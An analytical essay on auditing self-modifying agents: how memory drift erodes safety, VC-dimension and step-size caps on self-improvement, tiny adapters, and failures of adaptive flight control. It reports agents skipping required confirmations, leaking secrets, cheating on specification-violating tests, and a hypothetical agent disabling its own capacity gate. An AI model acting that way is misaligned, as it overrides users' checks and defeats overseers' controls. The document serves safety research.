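Xie and colleagues tested nine models, none newer than 2025, and tried two remedies. The first instructed the model to examine retrieved memories critically. The second added a tool for correcting entries the model judged misleading. In the question-and-answer cases, the model could also check facts on the web. The table gives the nine models' average failure rate in the third round.

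| Remedy | Questions, no feedback | Questions, biased feedback | Tool use, no feedback | Tool use, biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 86% | 84% | 90% |
| Safety instructions | 55% | 70% | 83% | 87% |
| Instructions and correction tool | 35% | 50% | 76% | 82% |

The correction tool worked best for strong models on the question-and-answer cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on those cases fell from 55% to 14% without biased feedback, and from 80% to 30% with it. Neither remedy helped much in the tool-use cases.

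It is harder to tell whether the models got worse as their memories grew. Without feedback, the average failure rate on the question-and-answer cases barely changed over the three rounds, from 76% to 78% to 75%. In the tool-use cases it rose from 76% to 84%, but the growing memory may not have caused the rise. When Xie and colleagues removed the memory, Qwen3-32B's failure rate in those cases still rose from 78% to 89%, much as it had with memory, so the later tasks may simply have been harder.

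Memory did matter in the question-and-answer cases, where removing it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round failure rate from 67% to 27%. The effect of biased feedback is also fairly clear, since one can compare the same round with and without it.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effects of growing memory from those of changing tasks. In an Enron employee's mailbox, they had seen an email assistant commit more violations as the company neared collapse, but so did an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. So they saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent on the same 40 requests with each copy. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory gave an unsafe answer, the agent without memory did not, and the unsafe content could have come from the memory.

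Measured this way, the harm usually grew. In a simulated medical practice and university office, the violation rate reached 30% to 50% for designs that search widely through old records. It stayed flat, mostly between 10% and 20%, for a design that favours recent messages. Most of the growth remained when the researchers shuffled the history, which suggests its content matters more than its order. These rates overstate everyday risk, because the researchers picked requests that had already made at least one design fail. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

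### Auditing an agent with an empty memory

An auditor who tested these systems before deployment, with nothing in memory, would have accurately reported a refusal rate above 99% for Qwen3-Coder and no unsafe choices by the seven models in the rating experiment. Those results would have been badly wrong as predictions of how the same weights behaved with a full memory.

These experiments don't rule out a bound, because they sampled behaviour in only a few memory states and none attempted a proof about every memory an agent might acquire. Software outside the model can easily provide some guarantees that hold for every memory. If a payment system releases money only after the account holder confirms, no note in the agent's memory can cause an unconfirmed payment. An auditor can check this by reading the payment system's code, without knowing anything about the agent's future.

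But the guarantee covers only what the payment system can detect. It would not have helped the user with the gunshot wound, because the harm came from the advice, and nobody has a specification of good medical advice that a program could enforce.

Auditors could also test each model with a variety of memories that already have content. These tests would be informative, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looked identical with empty memories and very different with skewed ones. However, the tests would cover only a small sample of the reachable set.

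### Reading, editing and deleting notes

A person can read an agent's written memory, unlike its activations, and can correct or delete false entries. This is why the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worried less about memory than about changing weights. Deleting the whole memory is a real safeguard because it returns the agent to the state that the auditor tested, although it cannot undo anything the agent has already done. It also removes anything useful the agent has learned, so operators will usually prefer to delete only the bad entries.

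That works when some entries are bad. MemEvoBench's correction tool succeeded as often as it did partly because the benchmark's memories contained identifiable errors. But failures can also come from entries that are all true. In one example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant had processed two legitimate emails, one saying that an employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and the other that a colleague would receive £25,000. It summarised them as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Someone reviewing the emails would have found nothing to delete, and even the summary would have looked harmless before the third employee asked.

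Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested OpenClaw and a similar agent called SecLaw with extra memory entries that had nothing to do with the task. In each test, the agent followed a saved note describing a routine job that could expose passwords or keys. The researchers kept the note the same and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of innocuous records of a developer's work. In all seven combinations of model and agent they tested, the agents exposed secrets more often as the records accumulated, and no agent ever flagged the problem. The researchers suggest that the extra text diluted safety instructions and made talk of credentials seem normal. Someone reading the memory could have fixed the saved note, but would have had little reason to object to any of the surrounding records.

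One solution is to inspect entries when the agent retrieves them, together with the request that triggered the retrieval. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this for office assistants before the model writes its answer. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical practice and 98% in the university office. Judging by its overall scores, around half of its alarms, or slightly more, were false, so an operator would have to accept many needless interruptions.

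The most direct test of whether reading helps is *The Memory Trap*, by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and Anthropic. They had Claude models perform minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the model wrote a note about this. In new sessions, the models then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changes to payments, where they should have asked the user or run a check first.

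Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped that step less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. One of Sonnet's notes recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

A careful reader might have objected to that note, but Liang and colleagues concluded that reading the notes is not enough. They had 599 notes rated on a five-level scale of how much each permitted, and 93% were broader than what the user had said. However, the ratings did not consistently predict how often the notes led to unsafe actions. When the researchers gave the agents the original transcripts, which are faithful records with nothing to correct, the rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%, because the agents drew a broader rule from the transcripts than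 they contained.

In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests, as they should have, and took notes on how they had done it. The researchers then gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by violating the specification. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5.

If reading a note does not reveal its effects, an operator can try it out before storing it. But two notes can earn the same score on every trial task and still lead to different behaviour, so a checker that uses only the scores cannot tell them apart. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) constructs a rival note that earns the same scores, for instance by changing one condition, such as a check that must come before an action. It replays the same tasks with each note and has a language model compare the two runs. On notes for simulated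 retail and airline service, this raised the average chance of ranking a harmful note as riskier than a harmless one from 68% to 83%. The researchers point out that preferring one note to another does not show that either is safe.

Having the model rewrite its memory to clean it up carries its own risk. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 repeatedly condensed its experience of 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory. After ten passes through the puzzles, it could no longer solve 40% of them. This is a loss of usefulness rather than safety, but it means an operator can't assume that tidying the memory improves it.

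Testing updates before storing them can make harmful ones rare. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), 2.5% to 4.5% of the updates stored by the best versions of one such method later caused unsafe or incorrect behaviour. These versions usually ran 20 to 40 checks per update. Harmful updates can still accumulate over a long deployment. If each stored update independently had a 2.5% chance of being harmful, an agent that stored 100 of them would have about a 92% chance of storing at least one harmful update.

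## Capping how much a self-improving agent can learn

Most of the agents above changed only the contents of their memory. A self-improving agent may also change the range of things it can learn, for instance by moving to a larger network or adding functions to its library of tools. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) studies how far an agent can expand this range before its results on past data stop predicting its results on new data. The paper proposes a cap on capacity that designers would build into the learning rule, so an auditor could check it before deployment without listing any histories.

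The agent is a classifier. It has a hypothesis class, a set of rules that each label every input "yes" or "no", and it picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a training sample. It may then replace the whole class with another, but only after proving that the change raises its utility, a score that rewards a better fit to the data. The model builds on the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2005.

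### VC dimension

A hypothesis class can contain infinitely many rules and still have little capacity. One example is the class of rules that label a number "yes" if it is at least k, with one rule for each value of k. Some of these rules label 5 "yes" and others label it "no", but none labels 5 "yes" and 8 "no", because any k low enough for 5 is also low enough for 8. So the largest set of inputs that these rules can label in every possible way has one member, which makes their Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension 1.

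Polynomials give larger VC dimensions. Suppose each rule has its own polynomial of degree at most k and labels x "yes" when that polynomial is positive at x. Such a polynomial changes sign at most k times. The labels on k+1 points switch at most k times, so a polynomial with a root at each switch can produce any labelling. Alternating labels on k+2 points would need k+1 sign changes, which is too many, so the VC dimension is k+1.

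In that example the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable coefficients, but the two can differ. The rules "yes if sin(ax) is positive" have one adjustable number, a, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on well-chosen points. The dimension is infinite only if a can have unlimited precision.

The VC dimension matters because it limits how misleading a sample can be. Let R(h) be the true error of rule h, meaning the probability that it mislabels a new example, and let R̂(h) be the share of m sample examples that it mislabels. If the class has VC dimension K, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in it satisfies

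|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ c √((K + log(1/δ)) / m),

where c is a constant. The sample and the new examples must be i.i.d. data, but it doesn't matter which distribution they come from, so learning theorists call the result distribution-free. With a VC dimension of 100, 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the right-hand side is about 0.10 if we ignore c. A rule that got 5% of the sample wrong could then get as many as 15% of new examples wrong. Bringing the margin down to 0.01 would take about a million examples.

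### The reachable envelope

For an agent that changes its own hypothesis class, the relevant K depends on every class it can reach. Wang and colleagues define the policy-reachable envelope G as the union of these classes. They prove that self-modification preserves distribution-free learning guarantees if and only if G has a finite VC dimension. Such a guarantee means that for any margin and failure probability above zero, some number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution.

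Suppose first that the VC dimension of G is K. The inequality above then holds for every rule in G at once, with some margin ε. However the agent changes its class, it ends up with a rule from G, so that rule's measured error is within ε of its true error. The same is true of the best rule in the agent's final class. Because the agent chose the rule with the lowest measured error in that class, the chosen rule's true error is at most 2ε above that of the best rule.

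Now suppose that G has infinite VC dimension. Then for any sample size m, there is a set of 2m points that the rules in G can label in every possible way. Suppose each point is equally likely to be drawn and its correct label is set by a coin toss. After m examples, the agent has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest, so on average it will mislabel at least a quarter of new examples. Yet some rule in G labels every point correctly. The same construction works for every m, so no amount of data can guarantee that the agent will learn to label accurately.

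The polynomial rules illustrate both cases. If the agent may raise the degree by one whenever that improves the fit, with no upper limit, each class it adopts has a finite VC dimension, but the union of those classes has an infinite one. If the degree may not exceed 30, the union is the class of polynomials of degree up to 30, which has a VC dimension of 31.

Putting the same cap on every class separately is not enough, because the agent can choose its class after seeing its training data. Suppose there is one class for each finite list of inputs, containing a single rule that labels those inputs "yes" and everything else "no". A single rule cannot label even one point both ways, so every class has a VC dimension of 0. But the agent can move to the class whose rule lists exactly the positive examples in its data, and the union of these classes can label any finite set of points in any way.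 An auditor who measured each class as the agent adopted it would find a VC dimension of 0 every time, even though the agent had memorised its data.

Capping the number of parameters in a network avoids this problem if only finitely many architectures fit under the cap, because a finite union of classes with finite VC dimension also has finite VC dimension. The bound for the union can still be larger than the bound for any one architecture.

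### The Two-Gate rule

To keep the agent inside a bounded envelope, Wang and colleagues let it adopt a new class only if the change passes two tests. The capacity gate requires the new class to lie within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation gate compares the old and new rules on a separate sample and requires

R̂(new) ≤ R̂(old) − (2ε + τ),

where ε is the margin from the inequality for that sample and τ is the real improvement that the designers want. The 2ε allows for bad luck on both sides, since the sample may flatter the new rule by ε and understate the old one by ε. With high probability, then, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. The number of changes is therefore limited too. An agent that starts with a 40% error rate and cannot get below 10% can make at most 30 changes if τ is one percentage point.

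The validation gate can be very strict. With K = 100 and 10,000 validation examples, ε is about 0.10, so measured error must fall by more than 20 percentage points. An agent with a 15% error rate could never pass. ε is this large mostly because it must cover every rule in the family at once, which lets the agent reuse the same validation sample for each proposal. Testing one finished solution on fresh data needs far fewer examples.

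More data allows a looser cap, and Wang and colleagues suggest letting K grow in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. For example, K could rise from 100 at 10,000 examples to 10,000 at 100 million, while the margin falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Each sample size then has its own guarantee, and no single cap holds forever.

The researchers tried the rule on synthetic data, fitting logistic models of increasing polynomial degree to 150 examples and validating on 60 more. An agent that enlarged its class without the capacity cap ended with a test error of 0.409, compared with 0.350 with Two-Gate. The second figure was about as low as possible, because they had flipped 35% of the labels at random.

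But it is unclear how much the capacity cap contributed. The degree could not exceed 30 and the cap was 31, so if the researchers counted capacity as degree plus one, the cap never rejected anything and the whole effect came from the validation gate. The gate also depended on a constant, c, whose value the researchers chose themselves. With c = 1 and 60 validation examples, the error rate would have to drop by about 1.5, which is impossible because it cannot exceed 1. The researchers set c to 0.1, which reduces the required drop to about 0.15 plus the margin τ, but the theorem does not supply that value.

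### An agent that can edit its gate

All of this assumes the gate stays in place. If the agent can edit the gate, the gate is part of the learned state s, and only the mechanism that checks those edits is part of the fixed rule U. If the agent can edit that mechanism too, the same problem applies to it.

Wang and colleagues stop the regress by requiring that either nobody can change the gate or every permitted change preserves the same cap. The second option is an invariant like those in the sorting proofs, but it has to hold for a program that the agent may have written. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every proposed gate whether it enforces the cap. The agent could instead submit a proof with each proposal for a proof checker to verify, but then the checker must never change. An agent that can run code on the machine hosting the gate might also disable the gate without proposing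 a change.

### Limiting the total step size

An agent might keep its hypothesis class and rewrite its training procedure instead. For this case, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between training loss and true loss by limiting M, the sum of the step sizes in a run of gradient descent.

The proof compares two runs that use the same random choices but whose training sets differ in one of m examples. At each step of size η, one of two things happens:

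1. If the step uses an example that both sets contain, the distance between the two sets of weights grows by a factor of at most 1 + βη, where β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change.
2. If the step uses the example that differs, which happens with probability 1/m, the distance grows by at most 2Gη, where G is the largest possible gradient.

Adding up the expected growth gives a distance of at most (2G/m)·M·exp(βM). Multiplying by L, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, gives a bound on the expected gap between true and training loss:

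(2LG/m)·M·exp(βM).

With L = G = β = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.0005 when M = 1, which is an excellent guarantee. It passes 1 when M is about 6.6 and reaches about 44 when M = 10, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The bound is just as sensitive to β, since M = 1 and β = 10 give 4.4.

The two runs must also follow the same schedule of steps. An agent that shortened its steps whenever its training loss stopped falling would break this requirement, because changing one example could change the schedule. The requirement fits self-improving agents poorly, because they are supposed to adjust their methods in response to evidence. They may still use evidence that is independent of the training set.

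In an experiment with 500 training examples, Wang and colleagues stopped one learner when M reached 2.5 and let another run for 50,000 updates. The gap between test and training loss stayed small for the learner that stopped and grew for the other. If all three constants were 1, the formula would give a bound of 0.12 for the shorter run.

Capping M also limits how far the weights can move, whatever data the agent sees. Each step moves them by at most ηG, so they always stay within a distance GM of where they started. Like any drift bound, this does not limit the agent's behaviour.

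### Capacity does not distinguish good behaviour from bad

Swapping "yes" and "no" in every rule of a class leaves its VC dimension unchanged, because the new class can label exactly the same sets of points in every possible way. If "yes" means fulfilling a request, the swap turns a rule that refuses only requests for malware into one that fulfils only requests for malware. So any limit on VC dimension that admits the original class also admits the swapped one.

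The theorem limits error, so designers could try to define error so that harmful answers count as mistakes, but this works only as far as the labels are correct. The medical agents that learned from satisfaction ratings would have had low error measured against those ratings, and more ratings would only have provided further evidence that reassurance scores well.

Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. An agent that errs on 1% of requests could err on every request for malware if such requests are rare enough. The i.i.d. assumption is also doubtful after deployment, because people choose their next request partly in response to the last answer, and attackers look for inputs that make the agent fail.

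*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on this theory to argue that safety work on self-improving agents should focus less on whether an agent complies now and more on whether people can still teach it later. A capacity cap helps with this because, if the agent has learned something wrong, a predictable number of good examples is enough to teach it something better. The same property also helps anyone who wants to mislead the agent with bad examples.

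### Counting policies by bits

Counting the bits in the system's state gives a simpler cap. A state of b bits has at most 2^b values, so with π fixed the system has at most 2^b policies, whatever its history. This set of policies also has a VC dimension of at most b, because labelling b+1 points in every possible way would take 2^(b+1) different policies.

An agent with 20 bits of learned state can have 1,048,576 policies, few enough for an auditor to test each one, but with 1,024 bytes it can have about 10^2466. Because the count has to cover the whole learned state, few useful agents have one nearly as small as 20 bits. A small state can still be unsafe, since even the one-bit valve could switch to the forbidden policy.

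A cap on bits also rules out some very easy learning problems. The threshold rules have a VC dimension of only 1, but a learner with b bits can store at most 2^b different thresholds. Wang and colleagues prove that no learner with a fixed amount of memory can learn thresholds over all the whole numbers.

### Large effects from a few trained numbers

Experiments from 2026 suggest how much a few bytes can do when the rest of the system is a large language model. Developers often adapt such a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition called an adapter. The usual method, LoRA, adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, and for an 8-billion-parameter model this means training at least 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this to as few as one. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight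 matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V come from W and represent the directions in which it stretches its input most. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which every matrix in the network can share, so a single number can alter every layer.

The researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. Training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%, and training one number added about 4 percentage points. In a separate test on six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights.

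The training method also mattered. When the model learned to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces the model to store many irrelevant details of each solution, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt.

Capacity theory gives a useful number for the 26-byte update. There are 2^208 possible updates, and a standard bound for finite classes covers all of them at once. With 7,500 independent training problems and 95% confidence, accuracy on those problems is within about 10 percentage points of accuracy on new problems from the same source. For an update of 3 million numbers at the same precision, the formula gives a margin far above 100 points. The calculation assumes that the frozen model did not depend on the training problems. That is doubtful here, because Morris and colleagues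 mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar examples in pretraining.

An auditor can't use the calculation to predict which update the model will learn. Much of the new behaviour was probably already in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. If so, 26 bytes need only select a behaviour, which takes far less information than describing one. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of their best performance, so a cap in bytes may become less restrictive as models grow.

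Some models respond less strongly. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models in 2,098 training runs. Training four numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by 6.9 points with reinforcement learning and by 10.3 points with another search method. Reinforcement learning on up to four numbers added at most 1.9 points for Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B.

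Some of Qwen's gain may also come from more consistent answers rather than greater skill. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.9% of the GSM8K problems when it sampled words according to their probabilities, and 88.0% when it always took the most probable word. In runs that trained on other mathematics problems, an update of four numbers raised the first score by 8.4 points and lowered the second by 1.1. The update seems to have made the model choose its best answer more often without finding better ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics improved by about 9 points even when it always took the most probable word.

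None of these experiments tried to produce harmful behaviour with a few dozen numbers. Some evidence comes from *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), in which training a single adapter on a narrow set of bad examples made models misbehave more broadly. The effect was sensitive to small details of the data. A handful of good examples seemed to correct the behaviour, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misbehave and then behave well.

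A small update might at least be easier to interpret. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that an adapter for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full training with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. Some of the adapter's directions also appeared to have a single recognisable meaning. The researchers tried to confirm that these directions caused the model's behaviour by steering the model along them, but the results were inconclusive.

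If an agent trained only one two-byte number, that number would have at most 65,536 values. An auditor could build every possible model in advance and test each on 1,000 problems, without having to interpret anything. That would take about 65 million answers, fewer than Kulkarni and colleagues generated in their training runs. But each model would still be a language model that can receive any prompt, and it would keep learning from its context.

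## Adaptive controllers proved stable, and how they failed

An adaptive controller steers a machine and adjusts its own settings based on how the machine responds. It usually learns only a few numbers. Engineers have flown such controllers since the 1950s and proved theorems about them since the 1970s, so they have had decades to discover what the proofs omitted.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and reached 354,200 feet. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the top of a flight, so no single control setting suited both. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96. It compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the rate the pilot wanted and moved the surfaces in proportion to the difference. The size of the movement for a given difference is called the gain.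 The MH-96 kept separate gains for pitch, roll and yaw, and these were its learned state.

A high gain makes an aircraft follow the pilot closely, but if the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft shakes. As NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains, the X-15's MH-96 controller raised its gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it if the oscillation passed a preset level. The designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data to set the gain this way. In a simulator, the controller kept the aircraft flyable even after engineers altered its aerodynamics so much that no pilot could control it unaided.

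The rule treated oscillation as a sign that the gain was too high, but other things could cause oscillation or hide it. Electrical noise drove the gain down when the pilot needed it high. Slack in the mechanical linkages absorbed small movements, so the gain could drift too high before any oscillation appeared. Large or rapid commands from the pilot could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then rose past its safe limit. On two flights this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their movement.

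The same problem recurred on 15 November 1967, on the last of the controller's 65 flights. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a scientific probe disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, came out of the spin about half a minute after reporting it, but in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up, killing Adams.

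Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had disengaged the MH-96, and the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

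In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. At 80 seconds they cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the gain began to oscillate. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not rock its wings excessively during the planned manoeuvre, and it never came out of its spin.

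The simulation therefore shows one way this controller could lose this aircraft, but the actual loss may have happened differently. In Barshi and colleagues' timeline, the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin, but in the simulation the surface stayed weak. The fatal oscillations also began after a recovery that the simulation did not reproduce.

### An early rule that failed without warning

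Nobody had proved that the MH-96 or the MIT rule, another early design, was stable. The MIT rule applies gradient descent to a controller. The designer specifies how the machine should respond, and the rule adjusts the controller to reduce the squared difference between the desired and actual responses. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) argues that practitioners have had good reason to distrust adaptive control, and gives the unpredictable failure of the MIT rule as one example.

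A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let y be the position of a machine, r a constant command, and θ the one learned number, and write y′ and y″ for the first and second rates of change of y. The machine obeys

y″ + y′ + y = θr,

and the designer wants it to behave as if θ were 1, so that y settles at r. After the desired response has settled, the MIT rule is

θ′ = −γr(y − r),

where γ sets the speed of learning. The standard test for linear equations shows that y settles if γr² is less than 1 and oscillates ever more widely if it is greater. With γ = 0.1, a command of 3 gives 0.9 and a command of 4 gives 1.6. An engineer who tried every command up to 3 would see the oscillations die away each time, and the same controller would then fail at 4. The machine responds to a change in θ only after a delay, and a larger command makes the rule change θ faster, until its corrections arrive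 too late.

### A proof that covers every plant

During the 1970s theorists began to design the learning rule and its proof together. The simplest example again has one learned number. Let x be an error that the controller should remove, such as an unwanted roll. The plant, which is the engineers' word for the machine under control, obeys

x′ = ax + u,

where u is the control signal and a is a constant that the designer does not know. If a is positive, the error grows by itself. The controller applies u = −kx, and its learning rule is

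k′ = γx².

So the gain k rises as long as there is any error. Any fixed gain above a would drive the error to zero, but a is unknown, so the controller has to find a large enough gain itself.

To prove that it succeeds, choose any number k* greater than a. The controller never uses k*, which appears only in the proof. Define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

V is never negative, and its rate of change is

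V′ = xx′ + (k − k*)k′/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x².

The terms in k cancel, and because k* is greater than a, the result is never positive. V therefore never rises above its starting value, which keeps both x and k within bounds. V also falls at a rate proportional to x² and can't fall below zero, so the total of x² over all time is finite. Since x cannot change abruptly, it must tend to zero. A quantity like V, which measures the distance from a goal and never increases as the system runs, is called a Lyapunov function.

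The bound on V is an invariant, and the proof holds for every a and every starting point. Unlike a cap on capacity, the proof covers behaviour, since it shows that the machine settles down. The clipped valve stayed shut whatever its sensor reported, but this proof relies on the plant's equation, x′ = ax + u, and so covers only histories that the equation can produce.

Even within those histories, an auditor who can't put a limit on a can't put one on x or k, although stability keeps both bounded for each particular plant. If we set k* equal to a, then V′ is zero, so x² + (k − a)²/γ never changes. Suppose γ is 1 and the controller starts with x = 1 and k = 0. If a = 1, the error x rises to about 1.4 before it dies away, and k ends at about 2.4. If a = 100, x rises to about 100 before it dies away, and k ends at about 200. Both runs are stable in the sense of the theorem.

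### Adding a disturbance and a lag

Suppose that something also pushes the plant with a small constant force d, so that x′ = ax + u + d. The error can no longer reach zero. When k is large, the error settles near d/(k − a), and the learning rule goes on raising k because the error is not zero. Solving for k gives roughly

k ≈ a + (3γd²t)^(1/3),

which has no upper limit. The proof fails because V′ now contains an extra term, xd, which outweighs the other term when x is small.

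With γ = 1 and d = 0.1, k exceeds a by 10 after about 33,000 seconds and by 20 after about 267,000. The error shrinks as k grows, so someone who watched only the error would think the controller was improving.

A large k does no harm in this idealised plant, but a real actuator, the device that moves a control surface, takes time to respond. If the actuator has two stages, each with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, and a = 1, the loop becomes unstable when k exceeds 16.2. With d = 0.1, k reaches that value after about 117,000 seconds, or a day and a third. With d = 1, it takes about 20 minutes. The error then oscillates and grows. Because x² is never negative, the rule can only raise k further, which makes the oscillations worse.

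### Rohrs' counterexample

The published algorithms were more elaborate than this one but had the same weakness. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined the main designs of the time and the assumptions their stability proofs shared.

The designer had to know an upper limit on the order of the plant's equations and the plant's exact relative degree, which is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the control signal appears. The relative degree is one in x′ = ax + u, and the two-stage actuator raises it to three. The proofs used it to make part of the control loop "strictly positive real", which implies that this part's response to a sine wave of any frequency never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle. Rohrs and colleagues objected that every physical machine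 has fast dynamics that its designer has not modelled, which add lag at high frequencies. The proofs also left out disturbances, which are unavoidable in a real machine.

They then showed that the learning rules had infinite gain, meaning that a limited error could produce an unlimited effect. These rules multiply the error by another signal from the plant and add up the result over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product contains the square of that sine wave, which averages one half instead of canceling out. The learned parameter can then grow in proportion to time, even though the error does not grow.

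This can destabilise the system in two ways. At a frequency where the loop lags by half a cycle, feedback that should oppose the error reinforces it, and the oscillation grows. At other frequencies, a persistent error can make the parameters drift until the controller would be unstable even if it stopped learning.

In the simulations, the designer believed that the plant obeyed y′ = −y + 2u and wanted its output y to follow a command r as smoothly as the model y_m′ = −3y_m + 3r. The simulated plant also had a heavily damped stage that the designer didn't know about, whose motions died away about 15 times as fast as those of the known part. The controller learned two gains, one on the command and one on the output. The output gain started at −0.65, and by the standard test the loop would have been stable with that gain fixed at any value from there down to about −17. The table lists the runs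 with this plant, with time in seconds.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seemed to settle while a gain drifted, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settled for a long time with an error, then unstable |

The loop lags by half a cycle at 16.1 radians per second, and Rohrs and colleagues chose the first command to exploit this. They made the command large so that the system would fail within a reasonable simulation time. When it failed, the gains were still well inside the region where a fixed controller would be stable. In a further run, they used less damped hidden dynamics and a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t. The gains drifted more slowly but didn't have to drift as far, and the system failed after about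 the same time.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". They argued that the gains will drift however small the disturbance is, and that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. The toy controller behaves the same way, so it lasted 100 times as long with a disturbance of 0.1 as with 1. A test flight of fixed length can therefore miss the failure.

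### Which inputs cause the drift

The counterexample does not disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, though Anderson describes it as an attempt to do so. The condition it violates is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so the proof does not cover a plant that violates the condition, but the plant may still be stable. Whether it is stable depends on the inputs, as the run at 8 radians per second without a disturbance suggests.

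Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, made this precise for controllers that learn slowly compared with the motion of the plant. Rohrs and colleagues had thanked Kokotovic for pointing out errors in an earlier version of their simulations. For one learned parameter and a repeating input, the criterion is the sign of

Σ Re H(jω)·|φ(ω)|²,

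where the sum runs over the frequencies ω in the signal that drives the learning, |φ(ω)|² is the signal's energy at each frequency, and H describes how the loop responds. The real part of H, written Re H, is positive at frequencies where the loop lags by less than a quarter of a cycle and negative where it lags by between one and three quarters. If the sum is positive, sufficiently slow learning is stable. If it is negative, the parameter drifts away, however slowly the controller learns.

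The older proofs required Re H to be positive at every frequency, but the new criterion allows some negative terms if the positive ones outweigh them. For Rohrs' plant at its starting gains, Re H changes sign at about 4.1 radians per second, so commands slower than that help stability and faster ones harm it. The criterion applies only near a setting at which the controller already works, and it doesn't cover fast learning or large errors.

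The repaired theorem is less useful to an auditor because it covers only inputs with enough energy at the right frequencies, whereas the original covered every input. A designer can choose commands that meet this condition but, as Rohrs and colleagues pointed out, cannot choose the disturbances. They also reported that filtering the signals only moved the dangerous frequency lower. Kokotovic and colleagues showed that a filter can help if the designer knows in advance at which frequencies Re H is negative and suppresses them.

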